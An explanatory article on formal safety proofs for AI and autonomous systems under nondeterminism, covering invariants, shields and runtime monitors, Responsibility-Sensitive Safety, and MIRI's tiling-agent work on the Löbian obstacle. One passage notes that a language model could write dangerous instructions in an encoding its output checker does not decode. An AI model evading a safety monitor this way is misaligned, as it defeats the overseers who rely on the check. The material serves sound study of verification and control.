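# Nondeterminism in formal proofs of AI safety: how proofs handle uncertain environments and agents, and what they then guarantee

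## What a safety proof claims and what it leaves open

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system does what its designers require. Chip makers use it routinely, and it also works on some large programs. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that researchers checked against a formal specification to get a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. A safety proof applies the same idea to AI by deriving, from stated premises, that a system meets a requirement such as "no collision ever occurs".

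A safety proof works on a mathematical description, and no description of a street or a hospital ward specifies everything that will happen there. No one can foresee every action of a system that learns, either. The proof therefore has to cover many possible courses of events, and how much it guarantees depends on how it covers them.

### The form of the claim

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property, and outputs yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property, and some tools provide a proof with a "yes". *Trustworthy AI* (2020) starts from an older, shorter version, in which verification checks whether a model satisfies a property, and explains that engineers add the environment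 to make their assumptions about it explicit.

Written out in full, the conclusion of a safety proof always has this shape:

> In model M, under assumptions A, system S satisfies specification φ.

M is the world model, a mathematical description of how the environment can respond to the system's actions. In the simplest case, it is a set of states and, for each state and action, the states that may come next. The specification φ is the formal statement of what must hold. A contains any other assumptions the proof needs, for instance that nobody in the building moves faster than three metres per second. The proof often represents S as a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, define a policy as a function from the history of states and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A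 deterministic policy is the special case in which each history leads to a single action.

Choosing φ takes some care. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally specify the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. They recommend specifying the whole car instead, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. This requirement is easy to state without referring to a neural network.

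A safety proof relates a system to the model M, but it does not show that M matches the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that spend money: a payment recorded as within budget does not establish that the seller charged no additional fees.

### What early writers meant by "provable"

The word "provable" caused confusion on this point in early writing on AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of safe advanced AI, tried to clear it up in a 2013 post, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, which begins with an example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could invert his encryption system only if they could factor a very large number. Mathematicians assume, but have not proved, that this is hard, and the system became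 known as "provably secure". Not long afterwards, Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker who tricked the user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choosing could break the system much more easily. Rabin's theorem was still true, but it did not cover that kind of attacker.

Sometimes the derivation itself is wrong. OMS, a digital signature scheme from 2007, came with a four-page security proof that contained an error nobody had noticed. Two years later, another team showed that they could easily break the scheme.

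MIRI concluded that nobody can be completely certain that a formal requirement captures everything that matters, or that a complex proof has no mistakes. "Provably safe" should therefore mean more confidence than we could otherwise have, not a 100% guarantee. The post also includes a slogan that an AI nobody has proved correct definitely will not work. This claim is much stronger, and the cryptographic cases do not support it.

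The best explanation of why MIRI cared so much about proofs, even though they do not bring certainty, is in a note it added to the post in October 2014. The note reproduces a mailing-list comment from September 2005 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI. Yudkowsky granted that an axiomatic system might be inconsistent. But *if* it is consistent, he argued, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten: "There are no independent sources of failure." A machine with ten thousand parts that can each break on their own will fail far more often than a machine with ten, but extra steps do not make a valid derivation less reliable, because each step follows necessarily from what came before. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that rewrites its own code and proves each rewrite correct, so the number of steps could become very large.

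His remark is about machine-checked proofs, and the four pages on OMS were not a machine-checked proof. It is also about whether the derivation is reliable, not whether the thing it describes is. MIRI suspected that when Yudkowsky talked about proof, he was referring to an AI's internal structure rather than its behaviour in the physical world.

### When more than one thing can happen

In a deterministic model every action has exactly one result. A system with a deterministic policy then produces a single run from any given starting point, and "S satisfies φ" is a statement about that run. Once M allows several results for the same action, the runs branch, and the claim needs a quantifier:

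$$\text{for every run } r \text{ of } S \text{ in } M \text{ that respects } A,\quad \varphi(r) \text{ holds.}$$

Historically, requiring every run to succeed was not the obvious choice. *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (Apt and Olderog, 2023) recounts that Alan Turing mentioned "choice machines", which halt at an ambiguous point until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice, but did not pursue the idea. In 1959 Rabin and Dana Scott introduced automata that may move to any of several next states and accept an input if *some* run succeeds. That suits a search problem, where one good path is enough. In 1975 Edsger Dijkstra instead presented a small programming language in which a program with open choices is correct only if *all* its executions reach the required result. Computer scientists later called the first reading angelic and the second demonic.

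Safety proofs use the demonic, or worst-case, reading of nondeterminism. The proof must hold however the open choices are made, as if an opponent made them. A robot must avoid the pedestrian on every possible run, not just one. Dijkstra confessed to "considerable mental resistance" before he could take nondeterministic programs seriously, and a year later he was calling nondeterminacy "the normal situation". Verification followed him in treating it as normal. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) summarises the classical approach as one in which nondeterministic models cover all possible behaviours of both the system and the environment, and an algorithm decides whether all the executions are correct.

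A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs without going through each one. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that the premises of such a proof concern single states and single steps, so a prover can establish them from the program's code without following any run. Testing cannot establish safety for every run, because any list of test runs is finite. Undecidability means that no single procedure can settle the safety of all programs. The same paper points out that, contrary to a common misreading, this does not stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe.

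When the branches have probabilities, a proof can establish the weaker claim that φ holds with probability at least 1 − ε for some small ε. Research agendas now allow either kind of result. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes systems that meet their specification either with certainty or with a guaranteed probability, and the framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) also allows a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

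### Three things that share one name

People use "nondeterminism" loosely for three situations that call for different proofs.

| Situation | In the environment | In the agent | What the proof must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open choice, no probabilities | a pedestrian | an action the design leaves unspecified | φ on every run |
| Chance with known probabilities | sensor noise | a randomised policy | φ with probability at least 1 − ε |
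| Chance with unknown probabilities | a new kind of vehicle | a learned component nobody can predict | φ with probability at least 1 − ε, under every distribution that might be the true one |

From here on, "nondeterminism" has its strict sense and refers only to the open choice. Programming theory uses separate symbols for open and probabilistic choice. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) has one operator that arbitrarily runs either of two commands and another that runs the first command with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. A proof about the arbitrary operator cannot use the probability of either command, because none is specified.

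A model may leave a choice open because a person, such as a pedestrian, is unpredictable. *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism* (2016) argues that a program can typically assume nothing about user input, because it comes from an unpredictable human who may choose to act as an adversary. A model also leaves choices open when it omits detail. If it records only whether a number is negative, zero or positive, then subtracting one from a positive number may give a positive number or zero, and the model does not determine which.

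Designers leave some of the agent's choices open on purpose. *Unifying Model Execution and Deductive Verification with Interaction Trees in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) lists deferred design decisions among the main uses of nondeterminism. One of Dijkstra's programs finds a point where a function is largest but does not fix which point it returns in a tie. The proof covers every tied point, so an engineer can choose among them later, perhaps for speed, without redoing the proof.

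Stochastic uncertainty is chance with known probabilities. Piribauer (2024), in *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes*, traces it to deliberate randomisation in algorithms and to component failure rates, and traces nondeterminism to unknown operating environments and user interactions. Sensor noise counts as stochastic once someone has measured how often the sensor is wrong. Randomising an agent's policy can help it reach its goal. Badings and colleagues describe an agent that cannot distinguish two states that call for different actions. If it always responds to what it sees in the same way, it can get stuck in one of them for good, but if it tosses a coin each time, it eventually reaches its goal with probability 1.

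When an outcome depends on chance but nobody can justify any single probability distribution for it, the uncertainty is called Knightian. For example, a new kind of delivery vehicle presumably brakes too late at some rate, but there are no records from which to estimate that rate. Badings and colleagues give a simpler example, a car whose mass is somewhere between 950 and 1050 kg. They see no logical justification for assigning probabilities to the car's behavior without information about which masses are more likely.

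A learned component raises the same problem inside the agent. Seshia and colleagues describe a neural network that is trained on millions of data points and may keep changing as new data arrive. Testing estimates how often it errs, but only for the data and version tested. One can carry the uncertainty about that error rate into the proof or, more drastically, ignore the rate and treat the component's output as an open choice. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines a "safety envelope" along these lines: the agent is safe if every state reachable under *any* policy it may generate lies in a given safe set. The verifier then needs to examine only the small mechanism that keeps the agent inside the set, not the unpredictable component.

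These borders depend on what the modeller knows, and sources draw them differently. The 2016 paper on angelic and demonic choice lists sensor readings among the open choices, while Badings and colleagues treat sensor noise as chance. *Refinement for Probabilistic Systems with Nondeterminism* (2011) argues that nondeterminism does not exist and only reflects ignorance of the actual probabilities, so it writes probabilities as expressions with unknown parameters. That may well be right about pedestrians, but a proof still has to cover the worst case. If nobody knows the parameter, the proof has to hold for every value from 0 to 1, including the two extremes, where the pedestrian is certain to stay put or certain to step out.

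### Why one future is not enough

Proving that the system is safe only in the most likely course of events would be far easier. But even a correct proof of this kind would not cover the other courses events could take, which are the ones where people get hurt.

Assuming a known environment does little harm with ordinary software, since the program runs on a fixed and known machine. The designers of an AI system know its environment only partially, which *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* identifies as the most salient difference between the two. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, found that formal models of a robot's physical surroundings had received limited attention, and that an implicit assumption of a static, known environment can often remain. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for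 AI Agents* (2026) argues that deterministic security rules cannot manage the ambiguity that software agents meet, and instead computes an upper bound on the risk of a violation.

So M should admit more behaviours, but a larger model supports fewer theorems even as it covers more situations. If M′ contains all the runs of M and some more, whatever holds on every run of M′ also holds on every run of M, but the converse may not hold. In a model where anything may follow anything, only trivialities are provable. Seshia and colleagues expect real difficulty well before that limit. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a model broad enough to include every real behaviour will probably include so many unreal ones that spurious bug reports make verification useless.

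If a proof fails in the larger model, the designer can strengthen the assumptions A, which makes the proof cover fewer cases, or prove a weaker property φ, such as a bound on a probability. Making the system S more cautious may also work, but an agent can satisfy its safety constraints and still perform its task poorly.

### A robot at a doorway

A robot crosses a doorway ten times. On each crossing it slips with probability 0.01, independently of the other crossings. A person may or may not be in the doorway. If the robot slips while someone is there, it collides with them. The specification φ is "no collision occurs in the ten crossings".

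The example mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The slip is stochastic, with a known probability. The person's presence is an open choice, meaning that the model assigns no probability to the doorway being occupied and allows for someone who turns up at exactly the wrong moments. If nobody had measured how slippery the floor is, the model would use a range of probabilities instead of 0.01, and the slip would become a case of Knightian uncertainty.

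If we remove the slips, the robot's motion is deterministic. A collision requires a slip and a person at the same time, so there can be no collision on any of the ten crossings. This proves φ without any assumption about the person, and the same proof would work for ten thousand crossings.

Once slips are possible again, the proof loses its only premise. Yudkowsky's remark still holds for whatever derivation replaces it, but the robot now has ten independent sources of failure, one for each crossing. Their independence is also an assumption and belongs in A, because a wet floor would make slips come in clusters. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* calls such independence assumptions unsafe and derives its bound without them.

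## Proving safety for every behaviour the environment might show

An engineer can prove a system safe whatever its environment does by listing what could happen at each step and finding a condition that none of these possibilities can break. This does not require predicting what the environment will do.

### From an unknown to an invariant

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a train that must not pass a point e because the rail network has not cleared the track beyond it. The train is at position x, moving at speed v. The driver can brake, which slows the train at rate B, or accelerate at rate A. The next decision comes at most T seconds later.

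The driver's next choice and its exact timing are unknown, so the proof starts by replacing each with a set of allowed values. The choice is "brake" or "accelerate", and the delay before it is anything from 0 to T. Each set must contain every value that can really occur, and may contain others. The resulting model, called an over-approximation, includes every real behaviour, so a safety proof about it also holds for the real runs.

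The second step is to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every allowed step preserves. For the train it is

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2B} \le e.$$

The fraction is the distance the train needs to stop, so the invariant means that the train could still stop in time if it braked from now on.

The proof needs a stronger condition than x ≤ e. A train travelling at 20 m/s one metre before the limit satisfies x ≤ e, but it will overshoot whatever the driver does. The stronger condition must rule out such states, and finding one is often the hard part of the proof.

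To check the invariant, take the two choices in turn. While the train brakes, every metre it advances takes a metre off its stopping distance, so the left-hand side stays the same. If it accelerates for the full T seconds, it ends up further along and faster. The controller may therefore accelerate only if

$$x + vT + \tfrac12 AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

A shorter burst leaves the train further back and slower, so the same test covers it.

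The third step shows that the invariant excludes harm. A stopping distance is never negative, so the invariant implies x ≤ e. Since the invariant is true at the start and every step of the system preserves it, it is true after any number of steps.

With v = 20 m/s, B = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and T = 1 s, the train needs 200 metres to stop. It may accelerate only if it has at least 230.4 metres left. Between those two distances it has to brake.

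Proofs can cover physical disturbances in the same way. In *Safe AI for CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or physical machines controlled by software), Fulton and Platzer (2018) model a car approaching an obstacle while an unknown disturbance d adds to its acceleration. They assume only that d lies between two bounds and that the upper bound, d_max, is smaller than B. The stopping distance then becomes v²/(2(B − d_max)). For the train, a d_max of 0.2 m/s² increases the stopping distance from 200 to 250 metres.

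The proof uses the worst value of d, regardless of how often it occurs. Fulton and Platzer do not think a disturbance with only a 5% probability can safely be left out, because it might still happen at some point on a long drive.

Fulton and Platzer explain that no single procedure can settle every case, so engineers build such proofs by combining manual work with heuristic automation in a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X.

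### The rules for open choices

The train proof checked separately that braking and accelerating each preserve the invariant. Both checks are needed because of a general rule about what Dijkstra called the weakest precondition. For a program α and a goal φ, the weakest precondition wp(α, φ) is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees φ after every run of α.

Write α ∪ β for a program that runs either α or β, with nothing to say which. Its possible runs are those of α together with those of β. For φ to hold after all of them, both branches must establish it:

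$$wp(\alpha \cup \beta,\ \varphi) = wp(\alpha, \varphi) \wedge wp(\beta, \varphi).$$

The command x := * assigns any value at all to x. It is a choice with infinitely many branches, so "and" becomes "for all":

$$wp(x := *,\ \varphi) = \forall x\, \varphi.$$

A test usually follows the assignment to limit the value. The command ?Q lets a run continue only if Q is true, so φ must hold after "x := *; ?Q" only for values of x that satisfy Q. The car proof models the disturbance d this way, with a test that d lies between the two bounds.

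Under the best-case, or angelic, reading, "and" becomes "or", and "for all" becomes "there exists". *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) defines angelic and demonic choice by this difference.

Both readings are useful when someone is still designing the controller. *CESAR* (2023) treats design as a game between the controller and an adversarial environment. The controller needs only one good action in each state, so its choice is angelic. That action has to work against every response, so the environment's choice is demonic. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) attaches a condition to each point in such a game, and the condition at a demonic choice must imply the conditions of both branches.

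After the design is finished, the proof can treat the controller's choice as demonic too, which means that every action that remains open in a state has to be safe. This makes the proof usable for learned controllers.

### Proving a set of actions safe

André Platzer's differential dynamic logic is a language for proofs about machines in which a computer makes decisions at intervals and physics does the rest. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that it holds after at least one. The claim about the train is then

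$$\textit{Init} \rightarrow [(\textit{Ctrl};\ \textit{Plant})^*]\,\textit{Safe}.$$

If the train starts in a state that satisfies *Init*, then however many times the controller acts and the train moves, it ends in a safe state. *Ctrl* always permits braking and permits accelerating whenever the test passes, and the proof covers every way the controller might choose between them.

Refinement replaces a system that allows several behaviours with one that shows only some of them. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) use the formal definition, in which α refines β if β can reach every state that α can reach. If β never reaches an unsafe state, neither does α. The train's safety proof therefore also covers a controller that saves energy and one that keeps to the timetable, as long as they accelerate only when the test allows it.

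The same is true of a policy produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The policy only has to be kept inside the set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a component called a shield that can do this in two ways. It can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose and correct the action only if it is unsafe. Either way, the proof doesn't rely on trusting the learner. According to the survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), researchers in formal methods mostly assume nothing about the inside of an AI system and allow for the possibility that it acts as an opponent.

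Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, turned this into an algorithm called Justified Speculative Control, which derives two checks from the proven model. The controller monitor accepts a proposed action only if the proven controller could have taken it in the current state. The model monitor accepts the change between the last two states only if it fits the model's equations.

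At each step, the model monitor first checks whether the latest movement fits the model. If it does, the learner picks from the actions that the controller monitor accepts. Otherwise, the learner may pick any action, because the proof no longer establishes which actions are safe. Fulton and Platzer proved that if the model is accurate, every state the learner reaches is safe, even during training. Their theorem applies to any learning method, since it assumes nothing about how the learner chooses.

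They tested the algorithm on a simulated cruise control, in which a car follows another and can brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-term reward for each action in each state. After training, they ran the learned policy from every starting state except those in which even full braking would end in a crash. After 100,000 training steps, the 12,848 starting states turned out as follows:

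| Learner | Crashes | Loses the car in front | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With the two monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The theorem predicts the result of zero crashes. The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the ordinary learner still crashed from four in five starting states after 100,000 steps. The monitors also did little to make the car useful. It followed steadily from more starting states than it did without them, but it lost the car in front from 96% of starting states. Fulton and Platzer claim that their method produced significantly fewer of these "fall behind" cases than ordinary learning, but their figures show more than five times as many.

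A second experiment deliberately violated the model by shifting the cars two units closer with 5% probability. The policy trained with monitors then crashed from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for the ordinary policy. This result is encouraging, but no theorem guarantees it.

Engineers may also have several candidate models and not know which is right. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer handle this with another worst-case rule. The learner drops a model once an observation contradicts it, and may take only actions that are safe in every remaining model. The guarantee holds if one of the initial models is accurate.

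### Any string a language model might produce

The same approach works for a language model that sends commands to a machine. The proof allows the model to output any string, just as x := * allows x to be any number, and a small verified program checks the string before the machine acts on it.

If a language model steers a warehouse robot, a checking program can accept only speeds between 0 and 0.5 m/s and turn any other output into a command to stop. The engineer then has to prove that the robot is safe at every speed in that range and when it stops. The proof doesn't involve the model's billions of parameters. It still holds if someone tricks the model with a malicious prompt, because it covers every string the model could output.

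A model on a shared server can give different answers to the same prompt even when a designer tries to make it predictable by setting its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the next word or word fragment with the highest score. The hardware rounds its sums, so the result can vary slightly with the order in which it adds the numbers, and that order can depend on how many other requests it is handling. A tiny difference is enough to flip a near-tie between two words, after which the texts can diverge completely. Repeatability would not help much anyway, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still give an unexpected answer to a new one.

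The weak point is the check, which has to recognise harm from the string alone. This is easy when the string is a speed but hard when it is free text. A model could write dangerous instructions in an encoding that the checking program does not decode. The program could reject whatever it cannot interpret, but then it would also reject a lot of harmless text.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies worst-case reasoning to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a proof because showing safety by test driving was impractical. They estimated that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours of driving would take about thirty billion miles, and that any change to the planning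 software would mean starting again.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model for self-driving cars, requires that a car never cause an accident, given reasonable assumptions about what others may do. It does not require absolute safety, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on all sides, cannot ensure that none of them hits it.

For a car following another in the same lane, the worst case goes like this. The front car brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and accelerates as much as it can in the meantime. After that it brakes, but only at the minimum rate it promises. The smallest safe gap is the distance the rear car covers minus the distance the front car covers, or zero if that is negative:

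$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right).$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b_r is its weakest braking and b_f is the front car's hardest braking.

In one example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car has a response time of 1 s, during which it can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the rear car covers 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 m during the response time and reaches 23 m/s, then needs another 23²/8 = 66.125 m to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe gap is 21.5 + 66.125 − 25 ≈ 62.6 m, which is just over three seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

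A good part of this distance comes from worst-case assumptions. If the rear car were guaranteed not to accelerate while it responds, 45 m would be enough.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that respects this distance never hits the one in front. The gap must become unsafe before any collision. At that moment the rear car starts its "proper response", braking at the minimum rate or harder once the response time is over. By the definition of the safe gap, it either stops short of the front car or gets back to a safe distance. In both cases, the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

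Strauss and Mitsch reproduced the proof in KeYmaera X. Their invariant resembles the train's. It requires that the rear car would stop behind the front one if, from now on, the rear car braked at its weakest and the front car at its hardest. They also used the best-case operator ⟨α⟩ to show that the formula cannot be improved, because with any smaller gap at least one run ends in a collision. They then refined the set of permitted accelerations to a controller with fixed choices and translated it into Python. The translation preserves safety under the simplifying assumption that the computer's numbers are exact. Their proofs cover movement along a lane, and they left sideways movement to future research.

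### Whether such a car is "provably safe"

Some advocates have presented RSS as evidence that provable safety can work for machines that move among people. One version of the claim was that if everyone follows the rules, cars using RSS will have accidents only when their sensors are wrong.

Critics called this plainly false. The road may be more slippery than the car's braking estimate assumes, and software with perfect sensor data may still misread the layout of a junction. Pedestrians do not follow RSS. In the critics' view, the RSS proof rules out accidents only in a very simplified world, and the hard part is extending it to real streets.

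Defenders of the claim changed "have accidents" to "cause accidents" and replied that the guarantee had always been conditional on its assumptions. They also argued that nobody should ask for more, because a system that had to prevent all harm to anyone near it would have to control everyone near it. One sceptic suggested the label "provable safety modulo assumptions", and the defenders adopted it.

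The RSS theorem about following distance assumes, among other things, that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 20 m rather than 25. A rear car that started 62.6 m behind and did the worst that RSS permits would then run into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold in this case.

But the formula contains only distances, speeds and accelerations, so it cannot determine who "causes" a crash outside the assumed limits. That is a separate judgement about responsibility, which RSS builds into its definitions. For example, a car with a green light may assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS for hitting them. That may well be sensible law, but it means the theorem does not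 guarantee that pedestrians won't be hit, as someone might assume from the words "provably safe".

### What worst-case proofs cost

Designers can make a worst-case proof cover more real situations by enlarging the sets of allowed values, but the system then becomes more cautious. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term of the RSS formula would disappear and the required gap would grow from 62.6 m to 87.6 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that every driver would then have to treat the car in front as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the limits.

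Some of the caution is due to limited knowledge of the system, which measurement can improve. Feng and colleagues extend the train model to a train that does not respond exactly as commanded. The shield initially allows for the weakest braking consistent with the available information, and becomes less restrictive as measurements tighten the bounds. If measurements raised the guaranteed braking rate from 0.8 to 0.95 m/s², a train at 20 m/s could start braking 210.5 m before the limit instead of 250 m. The method requires that new information never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. Because the measurements are noisy, the final guarantee is probabilistic.

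In the extreme case, caution makes the guarantee worthless. A robot that never moves will never collide with anyone, so a proof of "no collision" is as valid for it as for a useful robot. Refinement does not prevent this, because a controller that always brakes is a valid refinement of the train controller and inherits the whole proof. Fulton and Platzer remark that their cruise controller could satisfy its safety condition by always increasing the distance to the car in front, and the learned policy in their experiment did nearly that from most starting states.

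The problem also has a purely logical version, because a claim about all runs is true if there are no runs. In differential dynamic logic, a failed test ends the run, and a run that has ended cannot violate the safety property, so a controller whose tests all fail counts as safe. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm therefore assumes that the controller monitor always permits at least one action. Their theorem also covers models where this is not so, but then the learning process stops, whereas a real car with no permitted action would keep rolling.

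Progress has to be proved separately, and the worst-case reading makes this harder. Suppose a robot waits until a doorway is clear before it goes through. If the model allows any behaviour, we can't prove that the robot eventually gets through, because a person might stand in the doorway forever. The designer has to add an assumption, for instance that nobody stays longer than ten minutes. Refinement can also invalidate claims about what is *possible*, because it may remove the runs on which the robot gets through.

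Secrecy can be lost in a similar way. Suppose a specification lets a hospital robot take either of two corridors to any patient. Someone who watches the corridors cannot be sure of learning anything about the patient, because both routes are possible for everyone. An engineer then refines the design so that the robot takes the left corridor for infectious patients and the right one for the rest. The original design allowed every one of these trips, and the robot still never collides with anyone, but anybody in the corridor can now tell whether the patient is infectious. Refinement is guaranteed to preserve only properties that can be checked one run at a time, such as avoiding collisions, and secrecy can be checked only by comparing runs.

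The usual performance measures capture none of these drawbacks. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* points out that researchers commonly judge runtime checks by how much they slow the system down or how much their specification language can express. These measures are a poor fit when some over-caution is unavoidable.

### The doorway in the worst case

For the robot that crosses a doorway ten times, both the slip and the person's presence can be treated as open choices. Each crossing then has four possible combinations, because the robot either slips or does not, and the doorway is either occupied or empty. Under the rule for open choices, "no collision" must hold in all four. It holds in three but fails when the robot slips while someone is in the doorway, so it cannot be proven. The robot slips only once in a hundred crossings on average, but a worst-case proof must cover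 every possible slip, however rare.

The proof holds again if we assume that the robot never slips while a person is in the doorway. Nobody can enforce that assumption directly, because slips come without warning. It is easier to enforce the stronger assumption that nobody is in the doorway while the robot is crossing. A gate that stays locked until the robot is through would enforce this. Having the robot look first would not be enough, because someone could walk in a moment later.

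With that assumption, the invariant is "no collision so far". It is true before the first crossing, and each crossing preserves it because a robot that slips in an empty doorway hits no one. The proof then covers any number of crossings, even if the robot slips on every one, but it requires people to wait at the gate.

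## Proving that a successor is safe without knowing its actions or observations

A shield lets a learned controller choose any action that passes a test, which an engineer has written and proved adequate. An AI system that rewrites itself would have to write the test and prove it adequate without the engineer, and approve a later version of itself before that version has done anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on this problem at MIRI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The paper came out as an early draft, and a survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), still lists it as one.

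Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treat self-modification as a special case of an agent building a successor, possibly on the same hardware, and handing control to it. A tiling agent's decision rule approves building successors that use the same kind of rule, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. A self-improving system would presumably leave most of its design unchanged most of the time, so approving a near copy of itself is roughly a minimum requirement.

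The parent usually cannot work out what the successor will do. When announcing a later report, *Vingean Reflection*, MIRI (2015) explained that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. This is the Vingean principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Programmers whose chess program beats them cannot list its moves in advance, but they can prove that every move it makes will be legal. Similarly, the successor's actions may appear in the parent's proof only under "for all", as the controller's open choices do in a worst-case proof.

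### The parent's argument

G stands for the goal and N for the null outcome, the harmless default result when an agent finds no provably good action and does nothing. The letter b stands for the statement that the successor performs a certain action, and □φ for the statement that φ has a proof in the successor's logic.

The successor performs an action only after it finds a proof of b → (G ∨ N), meaning that the action leads to the goal or to the null outcome. If it finds no such proof, it does nothing.

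The rule accepts N, even though the agent wants G, because the successor may build a successor of its own, and that one may also fail to find a proof and do nothing. An agent that required a proof of G could never build anything that follows the same rule as itself.

The parent now reasons in three steps. It first reads the successor's program and checks that the program really follows the rule:

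$$\forall b:\quad b \rightarrow \Box\,(b \rightarrow G \vee N).$$

This doesn't require knowing which action the successor will choose or how it will find its proof, because the check covers only the part of the program that runs between finding a proof and taking an action. Doing nothing also passes, since it leads to N.

In the second step the parent relies on the successor's proofs, so that whatever the successor has proved about an action is the case:

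$$\forall b:\quad \Box\,(b \rightarrow G \vee N) \rightarrow (b \rightarrow G \vee N).$$

Together the two lines give b → (G ∨ N) for every b. The successor will take some action, so building it leads to G or N. This is what the parent's rule requires before the parent may act, so the parent builds the successor.

### Two registers

A small puzzle illustrates the guarantee. A machine has registers, which are places that hold a number, and the numbers in them must add up to 8 and multiply to 12. A correct entry earns $20, no entry earns $0, and a wrong entry costs $1,000.

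Suppose a parent leaves the puzzle to a successor. With two registers, the successor needs the roots of x² − 8x + 12 = 0, which are 2 and 6. Once it finds them, it can prove that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, so it writes them and earns $20. If it runs out of time first, it writes nothing and earns $0. It never tries 3 and 5, which add up to 8 but multiply to 15, because it has no proof that supports choosing them.

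The parent can establish all this without solving the puzzle. It has proved that the payoff will be $20 or $0, and therefore never minus $1,000. To prove that the payoff will be $20, it would also have to show that the successor finds the answer in time, and the simplest way to do that is for the parent to find the answer itself.

So the guarantee is that either the goal is achieved or nothing happens, and a successor that never does anything satisfies it too. The rule also excludes guesses that would raise the average reward. Someone who wanted a good average would guess whenever the chance of being right was above 1000/1020, or about 98%, but a tiling agent writes nothing even when it is 99.9% sure.

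### Why the parent cannot simply trust the successor's proofs

The second step causes most of the trouble. If the parent and successor use the same logic, the parent asserts that everything provable in its own logic is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this impossible. By that theorem, if a logic of the usual kind proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then it already proves φ.

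*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows how strange this is with the Riemann Hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers. If we could prove even the modest claim that "if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true", Löb's theorem would yield a proof of the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false. Critch also proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, so the difficulty does not depend on agents having unlimited time.

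If the parent's logic included the assumption that everything it proves is true, it would prove that every action leads to G or N, including writing 3 and 5, so the parent could not use its proofs to rule out unsafe actions. Without that assumption, which standard mathematics also lacks, the second step fails and the parent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

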